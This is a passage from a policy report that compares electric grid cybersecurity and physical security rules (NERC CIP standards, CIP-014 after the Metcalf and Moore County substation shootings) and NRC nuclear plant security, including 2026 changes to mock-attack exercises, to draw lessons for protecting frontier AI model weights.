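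FERC can describe a mistake without revealing who made it because 1,673 American companies must follow the CIP standards. A regulator overseeing half a dozen frontier AI developers could hardly publish a useful lesson without readers guessing the company, so it would have to choose more openly between naming violators and telling the public almost nothing.

### What compliance costs and who pays

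FERC estimates the paperwork each new standard will require, and its estimates are among the few firm cost figures available publicly. For the new standard on low-impact systems, it expects the paperwork to take each of the 1,673 companies 154 hours and cost each $14,938 over three years. It estimates that 406 small companies will each spend about $19,000 more, once, to implement that standard. FERC expects the virtualization standards to require about $49,000 of extra documentation from each of some 400 companies.

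Together the two orders will cost the whole industry about $45 million in paperwork, less than OpenAI reportedly spent to train GPT-4. This covers only the documentation of changes to existing rules. It leaves out most of the equipment, software and staff that a company needs to meet the standards, so a full CIP program at a large utility must cost far more than the utility's share of the $45 million.

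Many utilities can pass their security costs on to customers. A regulated utility has a monopoly in its territory, and its regulators set prices that cover reasonable expenses, often with a profit on money invested in equipment. Municipal utilities and cooperatives charge their customers or members in much the same way. But independent power producers sell into competitive markets and have to absorb any costs that the price of electricity doesn't cover.

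Like those independent producers, AI developers have no regulator guaranteeing that their prices will cover their security spending, and a developer that charges more can lose customers to a competitor. This is one reason to favor a common rule, since rivals under the same rule face similar costs. But foreign developers and companies just below the threshold wouldn't face them. For frontier developers, slower research is likely to be a more serious problem than the added spending, and paperwork estimates don't include it.

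### How well the rules work

Outsiders can't say with much confidence how well the CIP standards protect the grid. Mitch and colleagues compared this regime with six others and found too little public data on companies' actual security to conclude which approach works best. The secrecy about violations makes this lack of data harder to remedy.

GAO examined the standards in 2019 and found two weaknesses. The standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's general guide to good practice. And FERC had approved the threshold for the stricter rules without an analysis of what would happen if hackers attacked many dispersed facilities at once. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that made the first finding as evidence that industry-written standards may be less stringent than a government's own.

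The second weakness is more serious because most of the grid's covered computer systems are low impact. Each one matters little alone, but an attacker who controlled hundreds could cause a sudden imbalance that spreads across a region. An attacker could also use a weakly protected site to get into a more important one. These systems are also becoming more numerous. NERC's vice president of engineering and standards, Soo Jin Kim, has called the growing share of equipment outside the stricter rules a security risk, according to the American Public Power Association. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap*, an article from the regional body for Texas, describes the same trend and includes smaller solar, wind and battery plants in it.

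The standard FERC approved in March 2026 is a response to that danger. It requires owners of low-impact systems to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and look for malicious traffic entering or leaving. Two members of the public told FERC this was too little. Tammer Haddad objected that companies would have to detect an intruder without any firm duty to respond, and Michael Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and separation between parts of a network. FERC declined to add either requirement, replying that owners of these systems must already have a plan for handling incidents and that NERC was working on further guidance.

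Haddad's main example was Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024 US agencies announced that the group had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict. One victim, a small municipal electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, had the hackers in its network for more than 300 days before the FBI alerted it in late 2023.

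These intrusions don't prove that the CIP standards fail where they apply. According to the agencies, the hackers were mainly in ordinary business networks, which lie outside the electronic perimeter that the standards protect. The standards also largely don't cover small local distributors like Littleton's. But attackers can choose to start in the systems that the standards leave out. If a rule for AI covered only the data center, a developer could comply by protecting its training cluster well while leaving its researchers' laptops, email and chat systems unprotected.

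Critics also say that the regime rewards box-ticking. A company with complete records showing that it reviewed its patches every 35 days can still have an intruder on its network, and an audit based on documents may miss it. Staff who spend time assembling evidence for audits also have less time to review alerts.

Defenders reply that the standards were only ever a minimum. Folkerth, who spent five years as a CIP auditor, sees the low, medium and high requirements as successive baselines, with broader frameworks such as NIST's to guide companies in going beyond them. History partly supports the defenders, since some companies fell short of even the basic rules under the voluntary system. FERC also notes that the newest standards set objectives and let each company choose how to meet them.

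That flexibility can leave regulators knowing less about what companies do, which was the issue in a dispute over the virtualization standards. Some grid equipment, such as a sealed device with few security settings, can't do what the rules require. Until now, a company has had to apply for an exception and propose a substitute measure. NERC wanted to let companies decide for themselves that a device was incapable, choose their own substitute and keep the evidence for the next audit. FERC objected that neither it nor NERC would know how many exceptions existed or what companies were doing instead. It approved the standards, so companies will no longer need permission in advance, but it ordered NERC to write clear criteria, collect a report on each exception and send FERC an anonymized summary every year.

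An AI regulator would have to decide early who can grant exceptions. Developers would need them from the start, because the strictest protections for model weights depend partly on custom hardware that takes years to develop. If developers could privately grant their own exceptions, they would in effect be attesting to their own compliance with an outcome-based standard.

### Why the cloud fits badly

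The CIP standards were written on the assumption that a power company owns its computers and can identify them. Alrich, in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, traces this assumption to the standards' basic unit, the "programmable electronic device." A company must first list its devices, and the standards cover software only if it runs on a listed device.

Cloud computing doesn't fit this assumption, because a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft may move a customer's work among many machines in a day. The customer can't say which machine did the work, show its patch history or produce background checks on everyone with access to it. Energy Central's article concludes that most cloud use is impossible for medium- and high-impact systems because the provider can't supply the evidence auditors require. This has little to do with how secure the cloud service actually is. The article allows two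 exceptions, low-impact control centers and certain sensitive information held in online applications, but says that few companies use either because NERC has offered no guidance.

This reduces utilities' security as well as their convenience. According to Folkerth, who says the views are his own, software vendors are moving their products to the cloud, and the versions that run on a company's own machines are becoming more expensive and less capable. Some small operators already run their control centers in the cloud under the low-impact rules. As they add power plants, they are crossing the 1,500-megawatt threshold, above which they must follow stricter rules that their cloud systems have no practical way to meet.

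From January to August 2025, a NERC drafting team tried to adapt the existing standards to cover cloud services and add one new standard for the cloud, but the changes kept multiplying and the new standard looked likely to become very large. The team then proposed a parallel set, the 100-series, in which CIP-102 would correspond to CIP-002, CIP-103 to CIP-003 and so on.

The parallel set would differ from the old one in three main ways.

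- The basic unit would be a system or service, whoever owns the machines underneath.
- Each standard would state an objective, such as limiting access to people who need it. The company would write a security plan explaining how it meets the objective, and auditors would check that it carried out the plan.
- A company could choose, system by system, which set to follow. It would have to use the 100-series for anything with a cloud component and could keep the old rules for everything else.

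NERC (2024) says the rules aim to "enable but not require" cloud services. Most companies that commented on the team's proposal liked it, though many worried about keeping two sets of rules indefinitely. Morgan Lewis warns of duplicated paperwork and of gaps between systems under different rules. The firm also expects companies to find it harder to predict whether an auditor will accept their plans. A power company would then need a contract in which its cloud provider agrees to keep evidence and hand it over, because it could not otherwise prove that it met an objective.

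NERC published draft language for four of the standards and took informal comments from July 8 to August 21, 2026, with a formal vote expected later in the year, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). NERC aims to finish by the end of 2027, after which FERC would still have to approve the result. The Department of Energy published 244 pages of cloud security advice on December 1, but the advice is voluntary and does not resolve the compliance questions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*.

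Device-based rules would suit some AI sites better than they suit the public cloud. A training cluster built for one developer consists of known machines in a known place, which can be listed. The rules fit less well when the developer rents the cluster, because the developer must protect the weights while the cluster's owner controls physical access, staff and maintenance records. They fit worst when finished models serve customers from several clouds at once. To cover all three cases, a regulator would need something like the 100-series, with duties attached to the weights and contracts that give inspectors access to the owner's evidence.

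## The Metcalf substation attack and the physical security rule that followed

Until 2014, no federal standard specifically required power companies to protect the high-voltage grid against physical attack. The cybersecurity standards controlled who could enter a control room, but they didn't cover rifle fire through a fence. Such an attack occurred early on April 16, 2013, at PG&E's Metcalf substation south of San Jose, California, which feeds Silicon Valley.

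### The attack

A substation's transformers convert electricity between the voltages of different lines, and the largest weigh hundreds of tons. *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security* (Fugere, 2014) gave California's utility regulator a timeline of the night of the attack, and *Grid Security Gets Physical* (Power Magazine, 2014) adds when the shooting began.

- 12:58 a.m.: The attackers cut an AT&T fiber-optic cable.
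- 1:07 a.m.: They cut a second company's line.
- 1:31 a.m.: They start shooting.
- 1:37 a.m.: An alarm on the fence goes off.
- 1:38 a.m.: The first transformer alarm follows.
- 1:41 a.m.: Someone calls 911 to report gunfire.
- 1:51 a.m.: Police arrive, minutes after the attackers have left.

The attackers fired 100 to 120 rounds from outside the fence, damaging 17 transformers and six circuit breakers. Most of the damage was to the transformers' radiators, which leaked 52,000 gallons of cooling oil, and the transformers overheated and shut down. *Regulation of Physical Security for the Electric Distribution System* (Brinkman, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a paper by the state regulator's staff, reports that repairs cost about $15.4 million and that the substation was out of service for about a month.

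No customer lost power. PG&E rerouted electricity around the site, and nearby power plants made up the shortfall (Los Angeles Times, *Sophisticated but low-tech power grid attack baffles authorities*, 2014). Grid planners generally prepare for the loss of any single large substation. Low demand in the middle of an April night probably helped too. Brinkman and colleagues thought a similar attack in different circumstances might have been catastrophic.

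Losing several substations at once would be much harder to handle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015), manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and in 2010 delivery took between 5 and 16 months, sometimes much longer. Utilities keep few spares, and the country had fewer than 20 railcars able to carry the heaviest units. In March 2014 the press revealed a confidential FERC study that identified 30 critical substations. It reportedly found that losing as few as nine of them during peak demand could black out the country from coast to coast. Department of Energy officials had concluded that the study rested on "highly unlikely assumptions," so the figure of nine is best read as a disputed worst case.

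Nobody has established who attacked Metcalf. Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's chairman at the time, believed the shooters were skilled, and people briefed on the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that nearly every shot hit a transformer. But the trade site Utility Dive reported that the shots often missed targets the size of buildings and that the FBI thought a disgruntled former employee was the most likely culprit. If the FBI was right, one person with a rifle and some inside knowledge disabled a major substation for a month. Despite a $250,000 reward, no one had been arrested ten years later, according to Marketplace's *Are utility companies — and the government — ready for the next attack* (2023).

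PG&E committed $100 million over three years to strengthening its critical sites, including a wall around Metcalf. On the night of August 26, 2014, sixteen months after the shooting, burglars cut through Metcalf's fence and took tools and equipment worth $38,651. State investigators found that poorly trained guards had been unaware of the theft, and the regulator fined PG&E $50,000, Utility Dive reported.

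### A rule in eleven weeks

The attack got little attention outside the industry for almost ten months. Then the Wall Street Journal reported on it in early February 2014, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *In the Crosshairs*. On February 7, four senators, including Majority Leader Harry Reid, wrote to FERC urging it to act. Four weeks later, FERC ordered NERC to write a mandatory physical security standard within 90 days.

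NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods and filed its proposal on May 23, 2014, after 77 days. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, on November 20, and it took effect in October 2015. Grid standards normally take years. FERC didn't need a new law because Congress had already given it the power to order a standard, as the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* notes.

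FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), the order approving CIP-014, describes six steps.

1. A company that owns large transmission substations works out which of them could, if damaged or disabled, cause widespread instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures within an interconnection. An interconnection is one of the huge synchronized networks that make up the grid, and in a cascade each failure overloads something else. The company also identifies the main control center that operates each critical substation.
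2. An outside party with no ties to the company checks the list.
3. If another company runs one of the control centers, the owner notifies it.
4. For each site on the list, the company responsible evaluates the threats it faces and its weaknesses.
5. The company writes a security plan for the site and carries it out.
6. An outside reviewer checks both the evaluation and the plan.

The company makes most of the important decisions. It runs the analysis that determines which sites the standard covers, and it can reject the outsiders' recommendations as long as it records its reasons. The standard doesn't specify which attackers a site must withstand, and it doesn't require walls, cameras or guards. FERC had acknowledged in its March order that no "one size fits all" approach would work, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Develop Reliability Standards to Address Physical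 Security* (2014). Substations do vary, from remote desert sites to city blocks, but without specific requirements a regulator has little to measure a weak plan against.

In July 2014, FERC proposed that it and other government authorities be able to add sites to the list or remove them. Most commenters objected. Industry associations questioned whether FERC had the legal authority, and asked how a company could get a fair hearing about a site whose status was secret. NERC argued that the power was unnecessary because regulators could already make a company redo an assessment that was "patently deficient." FERC dropped the idea and said its staff would audit a representative number of companies instead. Audits are a weaker check than the original proposal, because an auditor has to show that a company's method was unsound before the list can change.

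FERC did tell NERC to remove the word "widespread" or find another solution. NERC's text covered sites whose loss could cause "widespread instability," but NERC had never defined "widespread," so an owner who read it strictly could have shortened its list of sites. KCP&L, a utility that had taken part in the drafting, agreed that the word was vague.

The standard leaves out power plants and backup control centers. NERC reasoned that destroying a backup center would have no immediate effect on the grid, because the main center would still be running. FERC also expected that most substations would not qualify as critical and that some companies would have none that did. Metcalf isn't an obvious case, since it was out of service for a month without causing a blackout. It could still qualify, because the test is what its loss could do under worse conditions.

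There is no official total for what companies have spent to comply. Some industry experts put it at up to $1 billion across North America, according to E&E News' *Gunfire on N.C. substations causes widespread power outages*. The estimate includes shielding for transformers, better fences and monitoring, and extra equipment that makes the grid less dependent on any one substation. The extra equipment can be the most useful, because a substation the grid can do without is a less attractive target.

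### Moore County

At about 7 p.m. on December 3, 2022, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina. Around 45,000 electricity customers, nearly all of those in the county, lost power, and schools closed. Duke took four days to reconnect everyone according to Practical Engineering's *What Really Happened with the Substation Attack in North Carolina?*, or five according to ENR's *Duke Restores Power, Hardens Grid After Substation Attack* (2022). ABC11's *Targeted attack on Duke Energy power grids in Moore County remains unsolved* reported three years later that the case was still open despite a reward of up to $100,000.

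The Moore County attack was far worse for customers than Metcalf, but it had little significance under CIP-014's test. The standard protects sites whose loss could destabilize an interconnection, and here a county lost power while the wider network kept running. E&E News notes that the federal rule doesn't apply to tens of thousands of substations that the states regulate. States were slow to fill that gap. *Physical Security of Electric Distribution Assets* (Battis, 2019) reports that California was the first to adopt physical security rules for local distribution sites, in January 2019, nearly six years after Metcalf.

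There is a serious case for the narrow scope. *Security and Resilience for California Electric Distribution Infrastructure* (Battis, Kurtovich and O'Donnell 2018) argues that even a coordinated attack on local sites is unlikely to set off a cascade, and that most incidents are vandalism, trespassing or copper theft. It favors balancing stronger defenses with quick recovery over fortifying everything. Brinkman and colleagues collected older figures that support this view. Between January 2013 and October 2014, utilities sent the Department of Energy 352 incident reports, about 130 of which involved physical attacks, vandalism or sabotage. Only two of those led to documented outages of more than two hours.

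The Moore County outage is consistent with this argument, because the grid as a whole was never in danger. But it shows how much harm can fall below the threshold. Losing two local substations left the county without power for days, and the federal standard did not require Duke to protect them.

### The review and NERC's answer

In December 2022, FERC ordered NERC to review whether CIP-014 covered the right substations, whether companies' risk assessments were good enough, and whether all high-voltage substations should have some minimum level of protection. Later that month, attackers damaged several substations in Washington State and caused more than 14,000 outages.

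NERC replied in April 2023, opposing a uniform set of minimum protections and not recommending that the standard be widened right away. According to Utility Dive, it said more data could show that other types of substation should be assessed, and it offered to hold a technical conference with FERC's staff on which types to study.

NERC was more critical of the quality of the risk assessments. Its staff found that companies were still carrying out the first step inconsistently eight years after FERC approved the standard. NERC's *Project 2023-06 CIP-014 Risk Assessment Refinement* was meant to fix this, and the first industry vote on a revised standard, CIP-014-4, closed on July 3, 2024.

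The two answers address different problems. Better assessments would catch a substation that should already have been on a company's list. They would probably not help sites like those in Moore County, which a careful engineer applying the same test would leave off. NERC's reluctance to set minimum protections is understandable given the number of sites and the cost of walls and guards, but it is harder to justify for cheap measures, such as blocking the view of equipment from the road.

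### What carries over to compute sites

The response to Metcalf shows that a regulator can produce a binding security rule within months of a public shock. But FERC already had the necessary power, and NERC had people who knew how to write grid standards. Congress would have to pass a statute before a regulator could do the same for training clusters. The speed also limited what the rule covered. In 11 weeks, NERC wrote a rule about how companies should plan, and let them choose the protections.

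A shock also has to be public to prompt regulation. The Metcalf attack damaged 17 transformers and was caught on surveillance video, yet FERC issued an order only after ten months and a newspaper story. The theft of model weights does no visible damage, and a developer that noticed it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A regulator that waits for an AI version of Metcalf could therefore miss the event that should prompt it to act.

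CIP-014's method of choosing sites would transfer badly to AI data centers. Like the test in the cybersecurity standards, it depends on a site's effects on the wider system, so it could miss a training cluster. Copying its treatment of backups would be a particular mistake, because a backup control center matters little while the main one is running, but a backup copy of model weights is worth as much to a thief as the original. Spare capacity on the grid makes the loss of any one substation less serious, but extra copies of the weights increase the risk of theft by giving thieves more targets.

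An AI regulator could, however, take the power that FERC gave up and add sites that developers had left off their lists. FERC worried about the resources it would need to decide which substations belonged on many companies' lists. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI regulator could examine every list itself.

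## Physical protection rules at commercial nuclear reactors

At commercial nuclear reactors, the government decides which attacks a plant must prepare for, whereas the substation rule leaves that decision to each power company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, describes an attacking force, requires each plant to be able to defeat it, and stages mock attacks to test whether the plant can. Few private companies face stricter security rules. Mitch and colleagues compared this regime with the grid's. In 2026 the NRC decided to halve its security inspections and eventually stop running the mock attacks itself, and it proposed loosening many of the security rules.

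### The attacker a plant must defeat

The design basis threat is the official description of the attackers that nuclear sites must guard against. It has been part of the rules since 1979, according to the NRC. The public text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), has one version for sabotage and another for theft. Power reactors must guard against sabotage that would release radiation. Two fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle uranium enriched enough for weapons and must also guard against theft.

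The attackers in both versions have military skills, are willing to kill or die, and know which equipment to hit. They carry explosives, incapacitating agents and automatic weapons with silencers, and they may arrive by land or water, in one group or several. An employee may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. The plant must also prepare for truck bombs, boat bombs, an insider acting alone and a cyber attack. The public text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs, which the NRC shares only with the plants.

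After the September 11 attacks, the NRC issued a 2003 order strengthening the design basis threat, its description of the attackers a plant must be able to defend against. It put the new requirements into a general rule with *Design Basis Threat* (2007). GAO reported in 2006 that NRC staff had first described a more dangerous attacker, then weakened some features after hearing from the industry, which created at least the appearance of industry influence. The NRC replied that it had to consider what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. A design basis threat is therefore partly an estimate of what attackers can do and partly a decision about how much of the defense a company should be responsible for.

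The NRC's rules leave defense against the most powerful attackers to the government. In the 1960s an opponent of two reactors planned for Turkey Point, Florida, argued that they should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The NRC's predecessor answered in 1967 with a rule, now 10 CFR 50.13, that plants need not defend against attacks by "an enemy of the United States," whether a foreign government or anyone else. The NRC later took a similar view of hijacked airliners, leaving it to the military and aviation authorities to stop them. Plants must still plan for the consequences. A 2009 rule requires them to have procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

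### Fences, guards and vetting

A second rule, 10 CFR 73.55, requires the plant to be able at all times to detect attackers, assess what they are doing, and intercept and neutralize them before they can seriously damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. This standard is outcome-based, but the rule also sets many specific minimum requirements.

Vehicle barriers stand far enough from a plant that a truck bomb exploding at them would not destroy essential equipment. Inside the barriers, a fence surrounds the protected area, with sensors to detect intruders and cameras that show guards what set off an alarm. Guards search people, bags and vehicles at the gate. The equipment that keeps the reactor safe is in locked and alarmed vital areas within the protected area. Staff monitor the alarms and cameras from two separate stations, so that attackers can't stop the monitoring by capturing one of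 them.

Plants organize their defense around what the NRC calls target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or uncover the spent fuel. Reactors have backup pumps, power and cooling, so attackers usually have to destroy several things in different places, and the guards succeed if they protect at least one item in each set.

At least ten armed responders must be inside the protected area at all times. A plant needs roughly 50 people to fill ten posts around the clock, not counting the officers who staff the gates and alarm stations. An attack could be over before outside police arrive in force, so the plant's guards have to be able to defeat the attackers on their own.

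The rules on insiders go well beyond the grid's check of seven years of criminal history. Before a worker can enter without an escort, the plant verifies their identity, checks their criminal and credit records, and arranges a psychological assessment. It then tests workers at random for drugs and alcohol, trains their colleagues to notice troubling behavior, and has supervisors review each worker every year. In vital areas, the plant normally relies on limiting who can enter. If it learns of a credible threat, it must also apply a two-person rule, which requires everyone in those areas to stay within a colleague's sight.

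A separate cybersecurity rule from 2009, 10 CFR 73.54, covers the digital systems that run safety, security and emergency functions, along with the equipment that supports them. Plants typically put the most important systems behind one-way links, which let measurements out to the business network but let nothing back in. Cybersecurity has been the weakest area in recent inspections. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2025 attributes 41 of that year's 61 findings at power plants to it. The agency expects the number to fall as the plants' programs mature.

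### How a mock attack runs

Since 2005, the law has required the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years at each site it selects. Each evaluation must include a mock armed attack, called a force-on-force exercise, that simulates the design basis threat as fully as practicable. The NRC must also limit conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

Under the program that ran through 2025, NRC inspectors first visited the site, counted the defenders and studied their positions. They used a model of the plant to work through possible attacks with its staff. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, the inspectors then wrote attack scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they had noticed.

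In the second phase, a trained mock adversary force carried out two of those attacks. The attackers tried to reach the equipment in a target set and simulate destroying it, and the guards tried to stop them. Both sides used laser equipment in place of live ammunition. A second shift of guards protected the plant in case real attackers took advantage of the exercise.

Inspectors gave each exercise one of four ratings.

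- **Effective:** The guards carried out their protective strategy successfully, in line with the plans the NRC had approved.
- **Marginal:** They saved at least part of the target set, but the attackers "destroyed" some of it before the guards stopped them.
- **Indeterminate:** Something artificial, such as a breakdown in running the exercise, made the result impossible to judge.
- **Ineffective:** The guards failed to show that their strategy worked.

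Plants rarely fail the NRC's security exercises. In 2024 the NRC ran 38 exercises and rated 34 effective, four indeterminate and none ineffective, according to the earlier edition of its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*. In 2025 it completed 33 and canceled three because of bad weather and a government shutdown. It rated 30 of the completed exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. From 2018 through 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year. In 2014 plants failed one of 23 exercises, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents*.

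Mock attackers did far better before 2001, exposing significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. Much of the plants' improvement since then is probably real, since they have added guards, barriers and protected firing positions. But the test scenarios are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better defenses and how much from easier tests.

### Were the tests too easy?

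In 2003, GAO reported that the NRC had held the older exercises at each plant only about once every eight years, that some plants used more guards in them than they normally had on duty, and that some guards carried rubber guns. The three-year cycle, the laser equipment and performance standards for the mock attackers came later and addressed much of this criticism.

Critics also objected that when the new program began in 2004, the industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the nation's plants, to supply the mock attackers. The NRC replied that its own staff designed the attacks and judged the results, and that no attacker took part in an exercise at his own plant. Another objection was that plants knew weeks ahead when the attackers would come. The NRC answered that a plant has to schedule a second guard force and that a surprise simulated gunfight could get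 someone killed. That is a good reason for giving notice, but it means that an exercise shows how well a plant defends itself when everyone is rested and expecting an attack.

### Peach Bottom

An announced exercise can miss guards who sleep on duty, as some did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 2007. In March, a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the NRC about the sleeping guards. The NRC passed the complaint to Exelon, the plant's owner, and closed the case after Exelon reported finding no evidence. Kerry Beal, one of the guards, had meanwhile filmed colleagues asleep in the room where armed responders wait for an alarm. He gave the video to WCBS, a New York television station, which contacted the NRC in September.

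The NRC then sent a special inspection team, which confirmed that guards had been inattentive on several occasions. The team concluded that other layers of protection had kept the plant secure. Exelon dropped Wackenhut and hired its own guards. In January 2009 the NRC proposed a $65,000 fine, a trivial amount for a company that earned billions of dollars a year.

The NRC had inspectors at the plant and a written warning, but it still needed a guard with a camera to show that other guards were sleeping. A regulator of AI developers would depend on insiders even more, because careless handling of model weights is harder to see than a sleeping guard. The strictest AI regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch includes protected channels for whistleblowers. The Peach Bottom case suggests that whistleblowers' complaints should go to investigators outside the company.

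### Penalties and secrecy

The NRC has stronger powers than its fine for Peach Bottom suggests. It can cite a plant for a violation, fine it, or change, suspend or revoke its license. An order to shut down would cost the owner far more than any likely fine. Inspectors rate most problems by color, from Green for very low significance through White and Yellow to Red. Anything above Green brings extra inspections or other action. The public learns that a plant has a security finding above Green, but not what it was.

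The NRC made 123 security findings in 2024 and 64 in 2025, including those at fuel plants, and only two in each year led to stronger enforcement. The agency attributes the drop mainly to fewer problems with cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and partly to its own shift toward what it calls risk-informed inspection. In June 2025 it also told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items its procedures require, unless a plant was performing badly. The drop may therefore reflect better security, less inspection, or both.

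The scoring of mock attacks was odder. All eight ineffective exercises since 2018 led to Green findings, the mildest rating available, even though the guards had failed to show they could prevent a simulated disaster. There is a case for leniency because exercises have pauses and artificial rules, they exist to find weaknesses, and the plant must promptly take temporary measures if one reveals a serious weakness. Still, a company that knew a failed exercise would lead only to a Green finding had less reason to prepare beyond the minimum.

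### What protection costs

Good public figures on the cost of guarding one plant are scarce, and many come from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade group, has said that plants expanded their guard forces by about 60 percent after September 2001, to roughly 8,000 officers, and spent more than $2 billion on security improvements. There were a little over 60 sites at the time, so the average was around 125 officers and more than $30 million per site. The industry has an interest in stressing the expense, but a force of that size is consistent with the requirement for ten responders at all hours, plus the other officers a plant needs.

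Researchers in a Department of Energy program on existing reactors have estimated that security accounts for about 7 percent of the cost of generating nuclear power, and that labor makes up half of that security cost. If generation costs around $30 per megawatt-hour, security at a single large reactor would cost about $17 million a year, though this is a rough estimate. A site with two reactors would not need twice as many guards.

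The NRC estimates in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) that its June 2026 proposal would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Almost all of the savings would go to the industry. The yearly average is about $45 million to $52 million, or less than $1 million for each existing plant site, and the average per site would be lower still if it included the new reactors and other facilities the proposal covers. If the figures above are about right, the proposal would cut the cost of security only modestly.

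### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its rules. One clause directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security and respond to "credible risks." The NRC has since changed how it inspects plants and proposed changes to its requirements.

The inspection changes came first. In February, Michael King, the agency's senior staff official, proposed replacing eight of the 11 inspection procedures with two new ones and checking cybersecurity every three years instead of every two (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). Inspectors would spend between 149 and 170 hours a year on a typical plant, down from 287, which for one inspector is a drop from about seven weeks of work to about four.

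King also proposed letting plants write the scenarios for their own mock attacks. The NRC would choose the targets, the routes of attack and the attackers' abilities, and it would approve the finished scenario. Inspectors would stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective, and a failed exercise would no longer count as a finding in itself. Plants would still have to correct any weaknesses an exercise exposed.

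The commissioners approved most of this in early April and went further on the exercises. King had wanted to run two during each inspection, because a single attack can end quickly and test only one part of the defense. Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026), which records the decision, keeps the number at one and has NRC inspectors observe a second exercise run by the plant. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will run no exercises and will observe only one per cycle. By then it also expects to stop supplying the laser equipment and mock attackers, according to the same decision.

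Two further changes did not need the commissioners' approval. The staff plans to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that caps how many of the design basis attackers' abilities a single exercise can include. It will also stop physically testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as crawling through a narrow opening that crosses the security boundary. King says inspectors will look for such weaknesses in other ways. The cap may well make exercises more realistic, since no attacker uses every tactic at once, but real attackers would not be bound by it, and the companies being tested are proposing how to set it.

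In June the NRC turned to the rules themselves. Its proposal would, among other things:

- end repeat checks of workers' credit histories, and drop the annual review for workers whose supervisors see them often;
- let plants audit their vetting programs every three years instead of every two, and their contractors' every two years instead of every year;
- reduce random drug testing for most employees;
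- let plants repeat criminal checks less often if they join an FBI service that reports new arrests automatically;
- excuse plants from psychological assessments if they can show that attackers could not cause a serious release of radiation, even with no guards or operators to intervene;
- let staff view secret security plans over a network, where the current rules require a standalone computer.

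The NRC took public comments until July 27. It had already dropped three older efforts to strengthen security for spent fuel and a future waste repository, citing the executive order among its reasons, as Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reported.

Supporters say the old rules no longer match the risk. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in a June statement from the NRC (2026) that the proposal would eliminate "unnecessary burden without compromising security." Newer reactor designs give this argument some support, because a small reactor that cools itself without power may offer attackers much less to sabotage. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for Alternate Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactor Proposed Rule* (2024) had already started from the premise that rules written for large plants might not suit such a reactor. McGuire, writing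 for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, welcomed the flexibility. The industry told King that removing "pass/fail" results from mock attacks would encourage plants to improve.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has pressed the NRC on security for decades, thinks the agency is giving up its most valuable test. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, called the new exercises a "stage-managed event" in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*. The group's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* suggests by its title that the group also sees a return to the past. In the summer of 2001, the NRC was preparing to try out a program in which plants would largely test themselves.

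King's paper lists some of the critics' points as drawbacks: scenarios could vary in quality, people might see the oversight as less independent, and the NRC might learn of cybersecurity problems later. It treats several of these as problems of perception, which seems too mild. A company that helps design its own test has a real conflict of interest, even if it behaves well.

The two sets of changes also conflict. The NRC wants to replace prescriptive rules with outcome-based ones, and there are good arguments for that. But as it reduces its detailed requirements, it has to rely more on testing whether plants achieve the required outcomes, and it is handing that testing over to others.

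*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that AI companies' demand for nuclear power to run their data centers has put pressure on regulators to relax long-established safety practices. The report is mostly about accidents and radiation, and it doesn't show that this demand caused the changes to security.

### How far the model fits AI

Like the NRC, an AI regulator could specify the kind of attacker a company must be able to defeat, then test whether the company can. The grid standards take a less direct approach. The regulator could start from RAND's security levels, which already sort attackers by their resources.

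Deciding which attackers an AI rule should require developers to defend against is difficult. The NRC does not require reactor operators to defend against enemy states, and its 2026 proposal cites this focus on "non-state actors" as one reason to relax the handling of secret documents. An AI rule with the same limit would stop at about SL3 and leave out foreign intelligence services. Reactor operators can leave enemy states to the military because it can see an approaching aircraft or landing force and try to stop it outside the fence. Foreign intelligence services get in through a developer's employees, suppliers and passwords, often in peacetime, and the military is not in a position to block them. The government could still take responsibility for missiles and commandos, but developers would have to do much of the work of defending against espionage themselves, with intelligence and technical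 help from the government.

A reactor's physical layout also gives defenders an advantage that a training cluster's lacks, because saboteurs have to destroy everything in a target set, while a thief needs only one complete copy of the model weights.

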